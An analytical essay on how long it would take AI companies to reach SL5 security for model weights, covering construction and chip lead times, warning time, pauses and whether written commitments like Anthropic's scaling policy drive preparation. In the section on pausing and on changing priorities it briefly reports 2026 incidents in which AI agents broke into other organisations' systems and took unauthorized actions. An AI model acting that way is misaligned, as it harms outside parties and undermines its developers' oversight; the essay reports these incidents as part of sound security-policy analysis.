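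Vetting and hiring can go on during construction, so they probably won't determine the finishing date if a company starts everything together. The law could still cause a delay. Nevo thinks proper screening may require changes to legal frameworks and exceptions in employment law, which a company can lobby for but cannot schedule. He points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US nuclear plants, as a precedent.

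### Research with no delivery date

People who agree that SL5 is hard disagree about whether it needs new science. Ladish called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety because he thinks nobody has to solve a new fundamental problem. But Thiergart and colleagues say that fully dealing with malicious training data will take breakthroughs.

Most of this disagreement seems to come from differences in scope. Ladish was talking about theft of weights, which was also the focus of RAND's 2024 report. The report left out attacks that poison training data and avoided SL5 measures that would need novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. Thiergart and colleagues also want to stop sabotage, which an attacker can commit through the training data. Preventing theft is mostly engineering work, but a company that also wants to rule out sabotage needs new discoveries.

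Engineering work can still be slow. RAND wanted more research and development on how to serve models to users at SL5, and suggested a new device modelled on hardware security modules, which are specialised chips that keep cryptographic keys inside and perform only a few operations with them. The new device would let approved software use a model without reading its weights.

Lead times can't be sensibly estimated for work that depends on a discovery. Thiergart and colleagues cite a 2018 survey whose title marked ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, and the problem was still open eight years later. Progress may be better over the next eight years, but if SL5 requires reliable screening of training data, its lead time is unknown. A company would have to accept the remaining risk or use much less outside data.

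Protecting research ideas is slow for other reasons. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some measures against the strongest state attackers might need government support and years of preparation.

### The parts side by side

Some of the work is much faster. Within weeks, a company can require two approvals for every operation on the weights, remove access from people who rarely use it, or ban phones from a room. Measures like these mostly need a decision and someone with the authority to enforce it, so a company could introduce many of them during activation. Anthropic's hardening drive in spring 2026 is an example of fast security work.

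| Item | Typical duration | What it waits for | Is retrofit possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large data centre in the US | About 24 months from approval, 13 in a fast case (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | Permits, power and parts | Not for the location; partly for the building |
| Connection to the US grid | Four years on average (Lovely) | Queues and grid upgrades | An existing site may already have enough power |
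| Shielded rooms at data-centre scale | No completed example to time | Final requirements and the building's design | Disputed, and unlikely on short notice |
| Accelerator security features | "Years", with no number (Thiergart and colleagues) | The vendor's next open design | No, but the owner can replace the chips |
| Vetted staff | Months to years for a government check (AI Frontiers) | Investigators, records and possibly new law | Yes, by vetting existing staff |
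| A security team of a few dozen | About two years at Anthropic (Ladish) | Recruitment | Yes |
| Reliable screening of training data | Unknown | A research breakthrough | Yes, for future data, once a method exists |
| Access rules and approvals | Probably weeks | A management decision | Yes |

Only the data-centre figure is based on a substantial set of measured projects. The grid figure is an industry average, and the hiring figure is one company's experience. The other figures are expert judgement, including the lead time for chips, which may well determine the finishing date.

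### Estimates for SL5 as a whole

The most specific estimate in circulation is five years, but it is less certain than it looks. In his February 2024 talk, Ladish said that RAND's work suggested some of the research and development might take "as long as five years", and added that he didn't know enough to judge whether this was true. Later in the talk, he gave five years as the time needed to reach SL5. RAND had published only a ten-page interim report at the time. The main chapters of the final report, which appeared a few months later, give no number of years for SL5. RAND's researchers wrote there that "some of these efforts may require years to implement".

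Nevo led that report. In his later proposal for IFP, he says the US is "years away" from such protection, again without giving a number. He wants the White House to coordinate his sprint over two to three years, but he does not promise a finished SL5 data centre by the end of that period. His plan starts with a feasibility study and small pilots, and moves to full-scale construction only after successful prototyping, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. If the study and pilots took one year and construction took the US median of two, they would fill all three years, with no allowance for shielding or new chips.

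His targets for hardware research are also modest. He wants new security technology to reach at least Technology Readiness Level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical maturity. At level 5, the main components work together in a realistic test environment, but they still have to be turned into a mass-produced chip.

In May 2025 Thiergart, co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, described its mission as giving American companies the option of SL5 within three years, so by about the middle of 2028. She also estimated that the effort was about three years late. By March 2026 the target had become 2028 or 2029, which left between 22 and 45 months, plus up to six months for activation. Thiergart and colleagues present this target as a goal rather than a forecast. The six months is also a goal, since nobody has yet tried to activate SL5.

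All of these estimates rest on expert judgement, and they aren't very independent of one another. Nevo's proposal builds on the RAND report he led, Ladish had talked to its authors, and the Task Force took its definition of SL5 from the same report. Everyone involved also wants more work on SL5. Their agreement is still useful evidence, because they know the subject and the construction data support their estimates, but it is weaker evidence than four separate studies would be.

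### Can money and effort shorten the wait?

The objection that lead times are elastic is good for only some items. A critic can argue that the usual durations describe organisations in no great hurry, and that a company or government that suddenly needed SL5 could move faster by spending more, running tasks in parallel, letting AI write the software, or beginning with one small site.

Extra money shortens construction more than it shortens other steps. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the speed of the fastest American projects mainly to helpful regulation. At Abilene, OpenAI's project received its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying. An Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana had nearly 500 megawatts of capacity within 18 months, partly because permitting and construction went on at the same time. But AI companies already have a strong incentive to pay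 for speed, since in the Carnegie model opening a year earlier is worth at least a doubling of the electricity price. The fastest commercial projects therefore probably show roughly the shortest time that money and cooperative officials can achieve at present, which is a little over a year for the first phase of a large site.

Money helps less with shortages. If a turbine maker has sold out, a buyer can pay to get a turbine sooner only if another customer is willing to give up its place in the queue. The US government could use the Defense Production Act to move a project to the front, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that such interventions can misfire.

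Lead times can also grow. Many critical data-centre parts come mostly or only from China, and Perrigo reports that many are on back order for several years. The Gladstone report predicts that China will delay deliveries if it believes the US is close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If that is right, a crash programme would face longer waits just as it began. A company that had bought its parts early would avoid them.

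Doing tasks in parallel can save a lot of time if the tasks are independent. Vetting does not have to wait for construction, and vendor negotiations can begin before a company owns any land. Planning can also be faster. Comer and Young report that their method helped executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months.

Other tasks depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. For example, an architect needs to know how strictly to separate the machines that hold the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues have left this open. A company in a hurry could build for the strictest answer and risk wasting some of the money. It can't do the same with a chip it doesn't design, because it depends on a vendor that has other customers and a fixed tapeout date.

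**AI-written software** could remove what used to be one of the largest obstacles. Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have codebases of up to billions of lines. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires software to come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier. Rewriting that much code by hand would take years. AI models can now do much of this work and help with formal verification, so engineers could replace a large amount of untrusted code much faster. Nevo also wants DARPA, the US defence research agency, to develop verification methods that non-specialists can use and tools that rewrite insecure software.

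However, software would probably not be the last part to finish. A proof about a program depends on the chip behaving as its designers described, and it does not cover radio leaks from a cable or an employee who has taken a bribe. AI could help a vendor design and check a chip faster, but a factory still has to make it. Attackers have the same tools, so defenders may need part of the time AI saves them just to keep up. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart mentioned that someone had used an OpenAI model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system.

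Confidence in AI security also takes time to build. Nevo told AI Frontiers that people trust cryptographic keys to survive a hundred million uses because of decades of trial and error, and that AI systems connected to the internet have no such record. He proposes quarterly exercises in which government hackers attack important AI systems using their full capabilities. On that schedule, a company that activated SL5 in six months would have been through about two exercises. More frequent tests would help, though an attacker who can spend several years on one target will still try things that a short exercise misses.

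**Starting with one small site** is the most promising shortcut. Nevo suggests pilots that run finished models but do no large-scale training, similar to the inference sites RAND considers possible with proven technologies. RAND's published summary gives no construction time for those inference sites.

Such a site would avoid several of the longest waits. Stargate Abilene had an estimated 100,000 chips and more than 200 megawatts of capacity in December 2025, or roughly two kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a site with 1,000 chips needs about two megawatts, which a company could find in many places without waiting for a new power station. The site also needs fewer vetted people and less repeated checking of software. RAND's claim about proven technologies suggests that it may not have to wait for a new generation of AI chips either, though only a detailed design can confirm this.

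Premise 2 is doubtful for a small site that only runs finished models. A determined government or company might build one in a year or two, although this is a guess until somebody builds a prototype. The premise is much more plausible for the network that Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, where a company trains new models and automates its research. Construction alone takes one to two years even when it goes well, and the chips could easily take longer. Three years or more from scratch seems a reasonable estimate for protection against theft alone, and nobody can give a date for the parts that depend on breakthroughs. A small site would still be useful in the meantime, at least for testing these guesses.

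## Need and notice: when preparation has to begin

A lead time of three years or more matters only to a company that will need SL5 and will get less notice than that. Both conditions are forecasts about AI, so people who accept all the construction figures can still disagree about whether anyone has to start now.

### Why automated AI research is the usual case

SL5 isn't obviously needed for most dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Google DeepMind's reasoning, which uses a scale roughly aligned with RAND's. For models that greatly help with cyberattacks, DeepMind recommends only level 2, because automated defences could offset some of the harm from a theft and stricter security would slow innovation too much. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends level 4, because anyone with such a model and enough computing power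 might soon reach capabilities far beyond the others on DeepMind's list.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more dramatic version of this case in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He worried most that China would steal an automated AI researcher just before AI started improving itself rapidly. China could then automate its own research even if it had been far behind, and the United States would lose its lead and the time that lead gave developers to make the next systems safe. He thought a theft of GPT-4 would matter little by comparison.

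DeepMind's recommendation is one level below SL5. Premise 1 also requires that a state would devote one of its few top-priority operations to the theft. That is easy to believe if an automated researcher is as valuable as Aschenbrenner thought. There is much less reason to prepare for such an attack if AI will only speed up research modestly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence against premise 1, because successful spies keep quiet and no model at the time could do the work that would make stealing it worth a billion dollars.

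### How long a stolen model stays valuable

The best closed models lead open-weight models, which anyone can download, by only months. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight models*. A state that spends years stealing a model might therefore gain only about half a year over someone who waits and downloads an equivalent.

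These averages may understate the advantage. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the leading open-weight model in AISI's study significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. If a company keeps its best research model to itself, outsiders can't measure how far ahead that model is.

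According to AISI, the half-year gap between closed and open models lets defenders use the best closed models to prepare before attackers have equally capable ones without safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar point about AI takeover, arguing that if closed models are safe and open ones are dangerous, people have about six months to plan. Theft of a closed model would take that time away.

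If automated research made progress ten times faster, six months would contain as much progress as five years do now, and a stolen model would go out of date sooner. Even without that speedup, a model stolen a year ago is well behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite annual growth of about threefold from better algorithms and fivefold from more training compute, or fifteenfold together. But a thief can set a stolen AI researcher to work on its own successor. Whether the thief then keeps up depends mainly on how many chips it has, so the ageing objection is strong when the thief is a state with few chips and weak when it is a state with many.

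Thiergart gives a reason for SL5 that holds even without a lead. If China had caught up, or was slightly ahead, each side would have more reason to sabotage the other. During rapid automated research, a company that lost a few weeks or months to sabotage might never recover. This argument answers the objection about open-weight models, but it depends on the hardest part of SL5, since nobody yet knows how to screen training data reliably.

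### Ideas that leak without the weights

Rivals can also catch up without stealing any weights. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese AI companies, but that several other factors matter at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese scientists. Aschenbrenner himself thought research ideas needed strong protection years before weights did. If the ideas are leaking, SL5 for weights may come too late to preserve much of a lead.

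One reply is that weights are useful immediately, while an idea is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage expects that protecting most research ideas would cost too much. He still thinks it matters who has the most capable weights, because ideas are useful only through better weights or better use of them. He adds that distillation will not always be enough, for example when a thief needs the original base model.

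Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how to do AI research. He makes an exception for models that have learned their developer's secrets, for instance by training on internal documents, because a thief can ask the model for them. An automated researcher would probably have learned from such documents, so the exception may well apply to the models SL5 is meant to protect.

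The reply is weakest when the attacker is a major state, which is the kind of attacker SL5 is designed to stop. A major state has engineers who can use a new training method, while a terrorist group could do little with one. Against such a state, protecting the weights probably does more to delay the loss of a lead than to prevent it. The value of that delay again depends on how fast research is moving.

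A less common objection is that better security could do harm. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* suggests that if theft were obviously easy, companies might decide not to create dangerous capabilities because they would expect others to misuse them. Jordan concedes that the case for security is much stronger for people who worry mainly about misuse. So far there is little sign of such restraint, since the largest technology companies are investing heavily in AI although their security is well short of SL5.

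Premise 1 is plausible for companies close to automating AI research, if automation greatly speeds up progress and a rival state has the chips to exploit a theft. It is much less plausible for the rest of the industry.

### How much notice a developer gets

If a developer is willing to pause, it can make up for some missing notice. Let *L* and *N* again stand for lead time and notice, and let *P* be the longest pause the developer will accept, all in months. It will have the protection when it needs it only if

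*N* + *P* ≥ *L*.

An illustrative 36-month programme that begins in March 2026 ends in March 2029. If the need arises in January 2027, around the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible for fully automated research, the developer has had ten months' notice and finishes 26 months late. It can either stop work for those 26 months or continue without the protection.

The table shows how late the same programme would finish with other dates.

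| Programme starts | Programme ends | Need in January 2027 | Need in January 2028 | Need in January 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | March 2029 | 26 months late | 14 months late | On time |
| January 2027 | January 2030 | 36 months late | 24 months late | On time |
| January 2028 | January 2031 | 48 months late | 36 months late | 12 months late |

How much notice a developer gets depends on what it treats as a warning. Tests give firm evidence but leave very little time to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that by 1 September, 25 days later, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. That threshold concerned hacking, and OpenAI's policy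 did not require SL5 for it. But a similar warning about automated research would leave no time to build anything.

Forecasts come earlier but are less reliable. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A company that treated this forecast as its warning in March 2026 had about 22 months until January 2028, still 14 months less than the illustrative programme takes.

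Aschenbrenner already wanted an immediate crash effort in 2024, because he thought AI as capable as people might be three or four years away and that weight security probably had "many years of lead times". A 36-month programme starting at the end of that year would finish at the end of 2027. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also argues that companies are probably further from reaching SL5 than from building models that warrant it.

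Premise 3 is convincing if "notice" means a test result. If it means a credible forecast, companies had some notice years ago and did not act on it, which suggests they lacked motivation more than information. A written commitment might help with that, but a better test for dangerous capabilities would not.

Very short timelines weaken the case for projects that take years. If automated research arrives in January 2027 and the decisive period is over within a year, a facility that opens in 2029 is too late to protect what matters, and the money would be better spent on measures that take weeks. But a late facility is still useful if models stay valuable for many years after the need first arises. An early start therefore helps most if the need is a few years away or lasts a long time.

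### Preparing first and activating later

The SL5 Task Force splits the work into preparation and activation. Preparation would have to begin years ahead, justified by forecasts. A capability trigger, such as a test showing that a model can do most of a research team's work, would start only activation, which the group wants to take no more than six months.

Once preparation is complete, the notice and any pause together need to cover only the activation time. If activation takes six months, ten months' notice is more than enough, and a developer with no notice needs a six-month pause. Finishing the preparation is the hard part. Suppose 30 of the 36 months in the example are preparation and six are activation. To have SL5 running by January 2027, the company would have had to start preparing in January 2024 and finish by July 2026.

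Splitting the work also postpones much of the burden on researchers, because the strictest rules can wait until activation. Brundage imagines a "security vs. convenience" knob that a company could turn up for its most sensitive models. Aschenbrenner expected tightening security gradually to slow research less than imposing extreme measures all at once. This suggests having a small team practise the strict rules before the trigger.

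### Building to the wrong specification

The two-stage approach partly answers a common objection to early commitments, that nobody can specify the right safeguards for a model that doesn't exist yet. A company can wait until shortly before activation to decide which model will need SL5, which test result should trigger it, and how its researchers will work that year. The choices it has to make early are more general, such as a site with room for shielding or an accelerator that keeps its host from reading the weights, and they would help against many kinds of attack.

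But a builder needs drawings, and the draft standard leaves some expensive choices open. Thiergart and colleagues think even the government's rules for secure rooms may need an update for AI data centres, and they say new evidence may change their own requirements. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open problem whether a company could keep running models for users at all under SL5. The answer affects how much computing capacity belongs inside the secure site.

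Events in 2026 also show how quickly priorities can change. RAND's 2024 report was mainly about outsiders stealing weights, whereas the incidents that made AI companies stop training in 2026 involved their own AI agents breaking into other people's systems. Isolation helps with both problems, so a company that had prepared for theft would not have wasted its money. But someone designing a site in 2024 might have paid too little attention to monitoring the model itself, and the next unexpected threat may have less in common with the one the site was designed for.

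A company can reduce this risk by doing the most adaptable work first, but can't eliminate it. The remaining risk lowers the value of early work.

### What the option is worth

Preparation is like buying an option: the company pays now for the ability to activate SL5 later, and may never use it. Let *C* be the cost of preparation, *p* the chance that the need arises, and *r* the share of the expected loss that being prepared would prevent. Preparation is worth its cost if the loss *H* satisfies

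*H* > *C* / (*p* × *r*).

*H* is the expected loss if the need arises and the company is unprepared, so it already allows for the chance that no thief succeeds. With a cost of $2 billion, a 30% chance of need and the risk halved, the threshold for *H* is 2 / (0.3 × 0.5), or about $13.3 billion. If thieves would succeed 40% of the time against an unprepared company, this corresponds to about $33 billion of harm per successful theft. These figures are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them.

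| Assumptions | Preparation pays if the expected loss exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| $2 billion, 30% chance of need, risk halved | $13.3 billion |
| Same, but a 60% chance of need | $6.7 billion |
| Same, but a 10% chance of need | $40 billion |
| Same, but preparation removes only a tenth of the risk | $67 billion |
| Same, but a 50% chance that the facility is the wrong kind and useless | $27 billion |
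| Same, but a cost of $20 billion | $133 billion |
| $20 billion, 10% chance of need, a tenth of the risk removed, 50% chance of the wrong kind | $4 trillion |

Someone who believes that a theft could decide which country first builds superintelligence will think preparation is worthwhile even in the last row, while someone who thinks stolen weights are worth half a year's advantage in an ordinary market may reject it even in the first row. They disagree mostly about *H*, so better cost estimates would not settle the disagreement.

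A company acting alone may not be able to halve the risk. Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security expert who estimated that China, if it made the theft its top priority, could probably still steal the weights even after a private crash programme to secure them. The calculation also leaves out the slowdown in research once SL5 is active. Brundage thinks no company could accept a 50% slowdown while its rivals carried on. If a company would activate SL5 in only half the cases where it should, the threshold doubles. This may be why DeepMind says that the whole field must adopt its level 4 recommendation.

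The calculation will also differ between the company and society. If the company would bear a tenth of the harm from a theft, the total harm has to exceed $133 billion before preparation is worth the cost to the company, even under the assumptions in the first row.

Doing the work in steps makes the option cheaper. Suppose the company spends $200 million on design and vendor negotiations in the first year, then reviews the evidence again, with a 50% chance of cancelling the remaining $1.8 billion. The expected cost falls from $2 billion to $1.1 billion. If the company never cancels by mistake, the threshold falls to about $7.3 billion. The design work has to come first anyway, so the review adds little time.

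### Pausing instead

A company could skip most of this and promise to stop if it needs the protection before the protection is ready. Several leading developers did stop for safety's sake in 2026, though a few years earlier it was reasonable to doubt that any would. OpenAI slowed model development in August after one of its agents hacked another AI company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It paused training of its latest models in late September, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training, although it had earlier said it wouldn't need to if it followed its safeguards.

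On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its newest model by at least six weeks (Associated Press, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if he was not satisfied with progress by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

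Twenty-six months is nearly nineteen times as long as six weeks. Short pauses suit work that takes weeks. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes how the company had added stricter isolation and encrypted its checkpoints when it released Astra in September. A company can't construct a building or redesign a chip during a pause that short.

The small gap between competitors makes a long pause even less plausible. If open-weight models trail by four months and their developers keep going, anyone could download an equivalent of the paused model about four months into the pause. The company would lose its lead, and after 26 months the model would hardly be worth protecting at SL5. Aschenbrenner described this dilemma in 2024, arguing that a country without the necessary security must either press ahead and let China steal the results, or wait for the crash programme to finish and risk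 losing its lead.

Pausing training also doesn't protect weights that already exist, because a spy can steal them during the pause. To protect them, the company would have to stop using the model, encrypt the weights, disconnect the storage and divide the key among several people. It could do this quickly and cheaply, and this may be the best protection available to an unprepared company, but it would lose the use of what might be its most valuable product.

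A promise to pause is more credible if the pause is short, the company has a comfortable lead, its rivals have to stop too and the danger is obvious. The pauses of August and September followed real break-ins, whereas a company that paused because of possible espionage would give up revenue over a theft that may never happen. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic is urging the federal government to adopt training pauses, which could remove much of the competitive penalty if they applied to everyone, at least within the United States.

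Preparation also makes pausing more credible, because it shortens the pause. A developer with no notice and no preparation would have to stop for the full three years of the illustrative programme. If the buildings and chips were ready, the pause would last six months, about four times as long as the delay Anthropic announced in November.

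## How a written commitment is supposed to move a company

Premise 4 is about how companies behave. Anyone who holds it has to explain why executives who accept the first three premises would still start too late, and how a written commitment could change that.

### Why good intentions slip

In economists' simple model of procrastination, people give extra weight to the present, so an unpleasant job with a distant payoff always looks easier to do later. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, analyse a version in which people multiply all future costs and benefits by a factor β less than 1.

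Suppose that starting a security programme today requires 100 units of money and disruption, that each quarter of delay adds 20, and that the company has to start within two years. With β = 0.7, starting next quarter feels like 0.7 × 120 = 84, which is less than 100, so the managers wait. A quarter later they compare 120 with 0.7 × 140 = 98 and wait again. They keep planning to start next quarter until they reach the deadline, when starting requires 260 units.

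Managers who could predict their own excuses would do much better. They would start after one quarter, at a cost of 120, because they would know that otherwise nobody would start until a year had passed, when the cost would be 180. Even after discounting, that feels like 126, which is still more than 120.

The model describes individuals, but the problem may well be worse in companies, since the manager who pays for a shielded building this year may have left by the time anyone needs it. In the model, only people who expect to procrastinate want to bind themselves. This is awkward for premise 4, because a company that feels sure it will start on time sees no reason to sign a commitment.

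Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a different problem, which affects even far-sighted planners. Suppose a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain. It wants people to believe it will never build dams there, but they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible policy. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Economists call the original plan time-inconsistent, because the best policy to announce is no longer the best policy when it has to be carried out.

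A promise to pause has the same weakness. Suppose a company announces that it will pause if a model needs SL5 before SL5 is ready. Its staff and suppliers expect that a pause will look far too expensive, so they see little need to prepare. When the model arrives, SL5 is not ready and a pause would last years, so the company carries on, as everyone expected.

The mathematics shows when a commitment helps. In a two-period version, *S* measures how well things turn out, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are other people's decisions in the two periods, and π₂ is the planner's policy in period 2. A planner who waits until period 2 to choose π₂ takes *x*₁ as fixed, and therefore ignores the term

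(∂*x*₁/∂π₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)].

The part before the bracket measures how much the policy people expect later changes their early decisions. The bracket measures how much those early decisions matter. If either is zero, committing in advance gains nothing by this route. For example, a promise about SL5 won't change a chip vendor's plans if the vendor doesn't believe it or would design the same chip anyway.

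The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set out in advance different responses to different circumstances. An if-then commitment is a rule of this sort, so it doesn't bind a company to do the same thing whatever happens.

### What makes a promise costly to break

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) how negotiators can gain by giving up some of their own freedom. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who says he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer has made an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take his limit seriously.

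Schelling was writing about opponents in a negotiation, whereas a security commitment mostly binds a company's later executives, but much of his analysis carries over. In one of his examples, a buyer commits to a maximum price by betting a third party that he won't pay more. Schelling pointed out that this bet is weaker than it looks, because the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it. A company can cancel a promise to the general public even more easily, since it doesn't need anyone's permission.

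Reputation can take the place of the $5,000, but Schelling noted that people then have to see both the promise and the outcome. This is a problem for security work, where a company has good reasons to hide the details from attackers. Anthropic (2026) redacts parts of its published safety roadmap, partly for this reason. The full version is available to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Employees can therefore notice a broken promise that customers and legislators can't see. An outside auditor with access to the full version could partly solve this problem.

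### What happens inside the company

Holden Karnofsky has given the most detailed account of how such a policy works in practice. He developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, as he disclosed in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the forcing function as fairly ordinary office pressure. Missing a public goal embarrasses the company, annoys its leaders and affects performance reviews. The document attributes most of the effect to everyone at Anthropic knowing that the leadership had publicly backed the goal. Anyone whose decision endangered the goal met resistance, and the decision might go to someone more senior.

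For SL5, this pressure would first matter when the company sets its budget. A security chief who wants a shielded building competes with teams whose projects will bring in revenue much sooner. If the company has already published the target, the chief only has to argue about how much money the work needs this year, not whether it is worth doing.

A commitment can also get departments with different managers to work together. Karnofsky's example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Researchers built classifiers, AI filters that block dangerous exchanges. Other teams then had to fit the filters into the live product and keep their running costs low. Someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and rule on requests for exemptions, and the companies that offer Claude on their own platforms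 had to run the same filters. Many of the people involved were busy with other priorities and had their own views about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work.

SL5 would need at least as much coordination among the people who buy land and chips, vet staff, write software and train models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this need for coordination as a reason for publishing goals. Such work takes collaboration and sometimes sacrifices from several parts of the company, and can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

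A written date also justifies spending before the need is visible. A recruiter can't hire for posts that nobody has approved, and a chip vendor is unlikely to change a design for a customer who might be interested one day.

Finally, a commitment makes failure harder to hide. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it published a report explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky says that when people later proposed changes to the safeguards, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain those changes in the next update. Having to explain them discouraged changes that would increase risk, though it didn't forbid any.

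Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something like its policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort. This is useful evidence for the weak form of premise 4, but it comes from someone who helped design the policy, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without one. The jailbreak filters were also mostly software, which a company can improve in months, so they are weaker evidence about whether a promise can keep a company funding a building for three years.

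Work can also get done without a public goal. In May 2026 Anthropic decided not to set a new goal for its data-retention project because it thought other internal processes would keep the work moving well enough. If that was right, it is a small piece of evidence against the strong form.

### Who can change a commitment

People use the word "commitment" for arrangements that differ a great deal in who can revise them and what a breach costs.

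| Form | Who can revise it | What a breach costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding promise in a company's policy | The company, by whatever procedure it has set itself | Reputation, the trust of staff, and any penalty the company has written into the promise |
| Dated goal | The company, usually with an explanation | Embarrassment, and a poor grade that the company gives itself |
| Recommendation to the industry | Whoever wrote it | Little or nothing, since nobody has agreed to follow it |
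| Contract | Both parties together | Damages, a lost deposit or the price of a release |
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator with delegated powers | Whatever penalties the law sets |

Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

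A written commitment can also include an escape clause. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky suggested one for early voluntary commitments, under which a company could stop following them if a rival without such commitments was close to building more capable models. This is reasonable for a promise to pause, which would otherwise hand the lead to the least careful company. It is much less reasonable for a promise to prepare, because a company can keep training models while it spends money on constructing a shielded building.

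Of the five forms, a contract may be the best fit for the slowest parts of SL5. An order for accelerators with particular security features gives the vendor its own reason to hold the company to the plan, and it starts the design work directly. A forfeitable deposit would work much like the $5,000 in Schelling's bet. But his warning about third parties also applies, because if chips are scarce, the vendor may be happy to cancel the order and sell its factory capacity to someone else.

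### The case against self-imposed promises

A written commitment is weak if the company that made it can rewrite it. By late May 2026, Anthropic had issued eight versions of its policy in 32 months, according to its version history. One revision, made the same month the company activated ASL-3, removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of the ASL-3 security standard. Mowshowitz calls the 2026 version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether its arguments for safety are good enough.

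Some people had taken the earlier versions of the policy as firm promises. One commenter on Karnofsky's post said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy tied the company to the mast. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what.

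His answer to the general objection is that revision is slow. He started pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and it took effect a year later, after a great deal of effort. That difficulty does make a promise harder to drop, but an SL5 programme probably takes three years or more. A company could make a promise, reconsider within months and still drop it before the most expensive construction began.

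Central banking suggests a stronger arrangement. Strict rules would stop governments from printing too much money, but would also make it hard to respond to surprises. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) describes how several countries later gave monetary policy decisions to independent central banks with price-stability targets set in advance. An AI company could similarly let an outside body decide whether to weaken or postpone a step in its roadmap. The company would keep some flexibility, but the executives who would save money by cancelling the step would no longer decide.

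**Distant promises tend to be vague.** Anthropic chose to leave its levels above ASL-3 largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. When the company began to prepare for ASL-4, Karnofsky found that the urgency had gone. The goals seemed "daunting and abstract", and the company seemed to have to choose between long shots and gradual improvements that might not be enough.

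Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record. SL5 looks like a poor target by that standard, because he sees no plausible way to protect weights against state-backed programmes within about two years, short of pausing AI development or slowing it to a similar degree.

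But his argument applies mainly to promises about the finished protection. No company can reach SL5 in two years, but one could agree on a chip specification with a vendor or finish a shielded test room in that time. A roadmap of such steps would give each team an achievable goal and would be easier to check than a promise to be secure.

Early promises may also commit a company to the wrong measures. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on stopping weight theft, and especially on limiting how fast data could leave its network, led it to neglect duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. He also warns of goodharting, where people meet the letter of a requirement but miss its purpose. He thinks this is likely when they find the requirement unreasonable.

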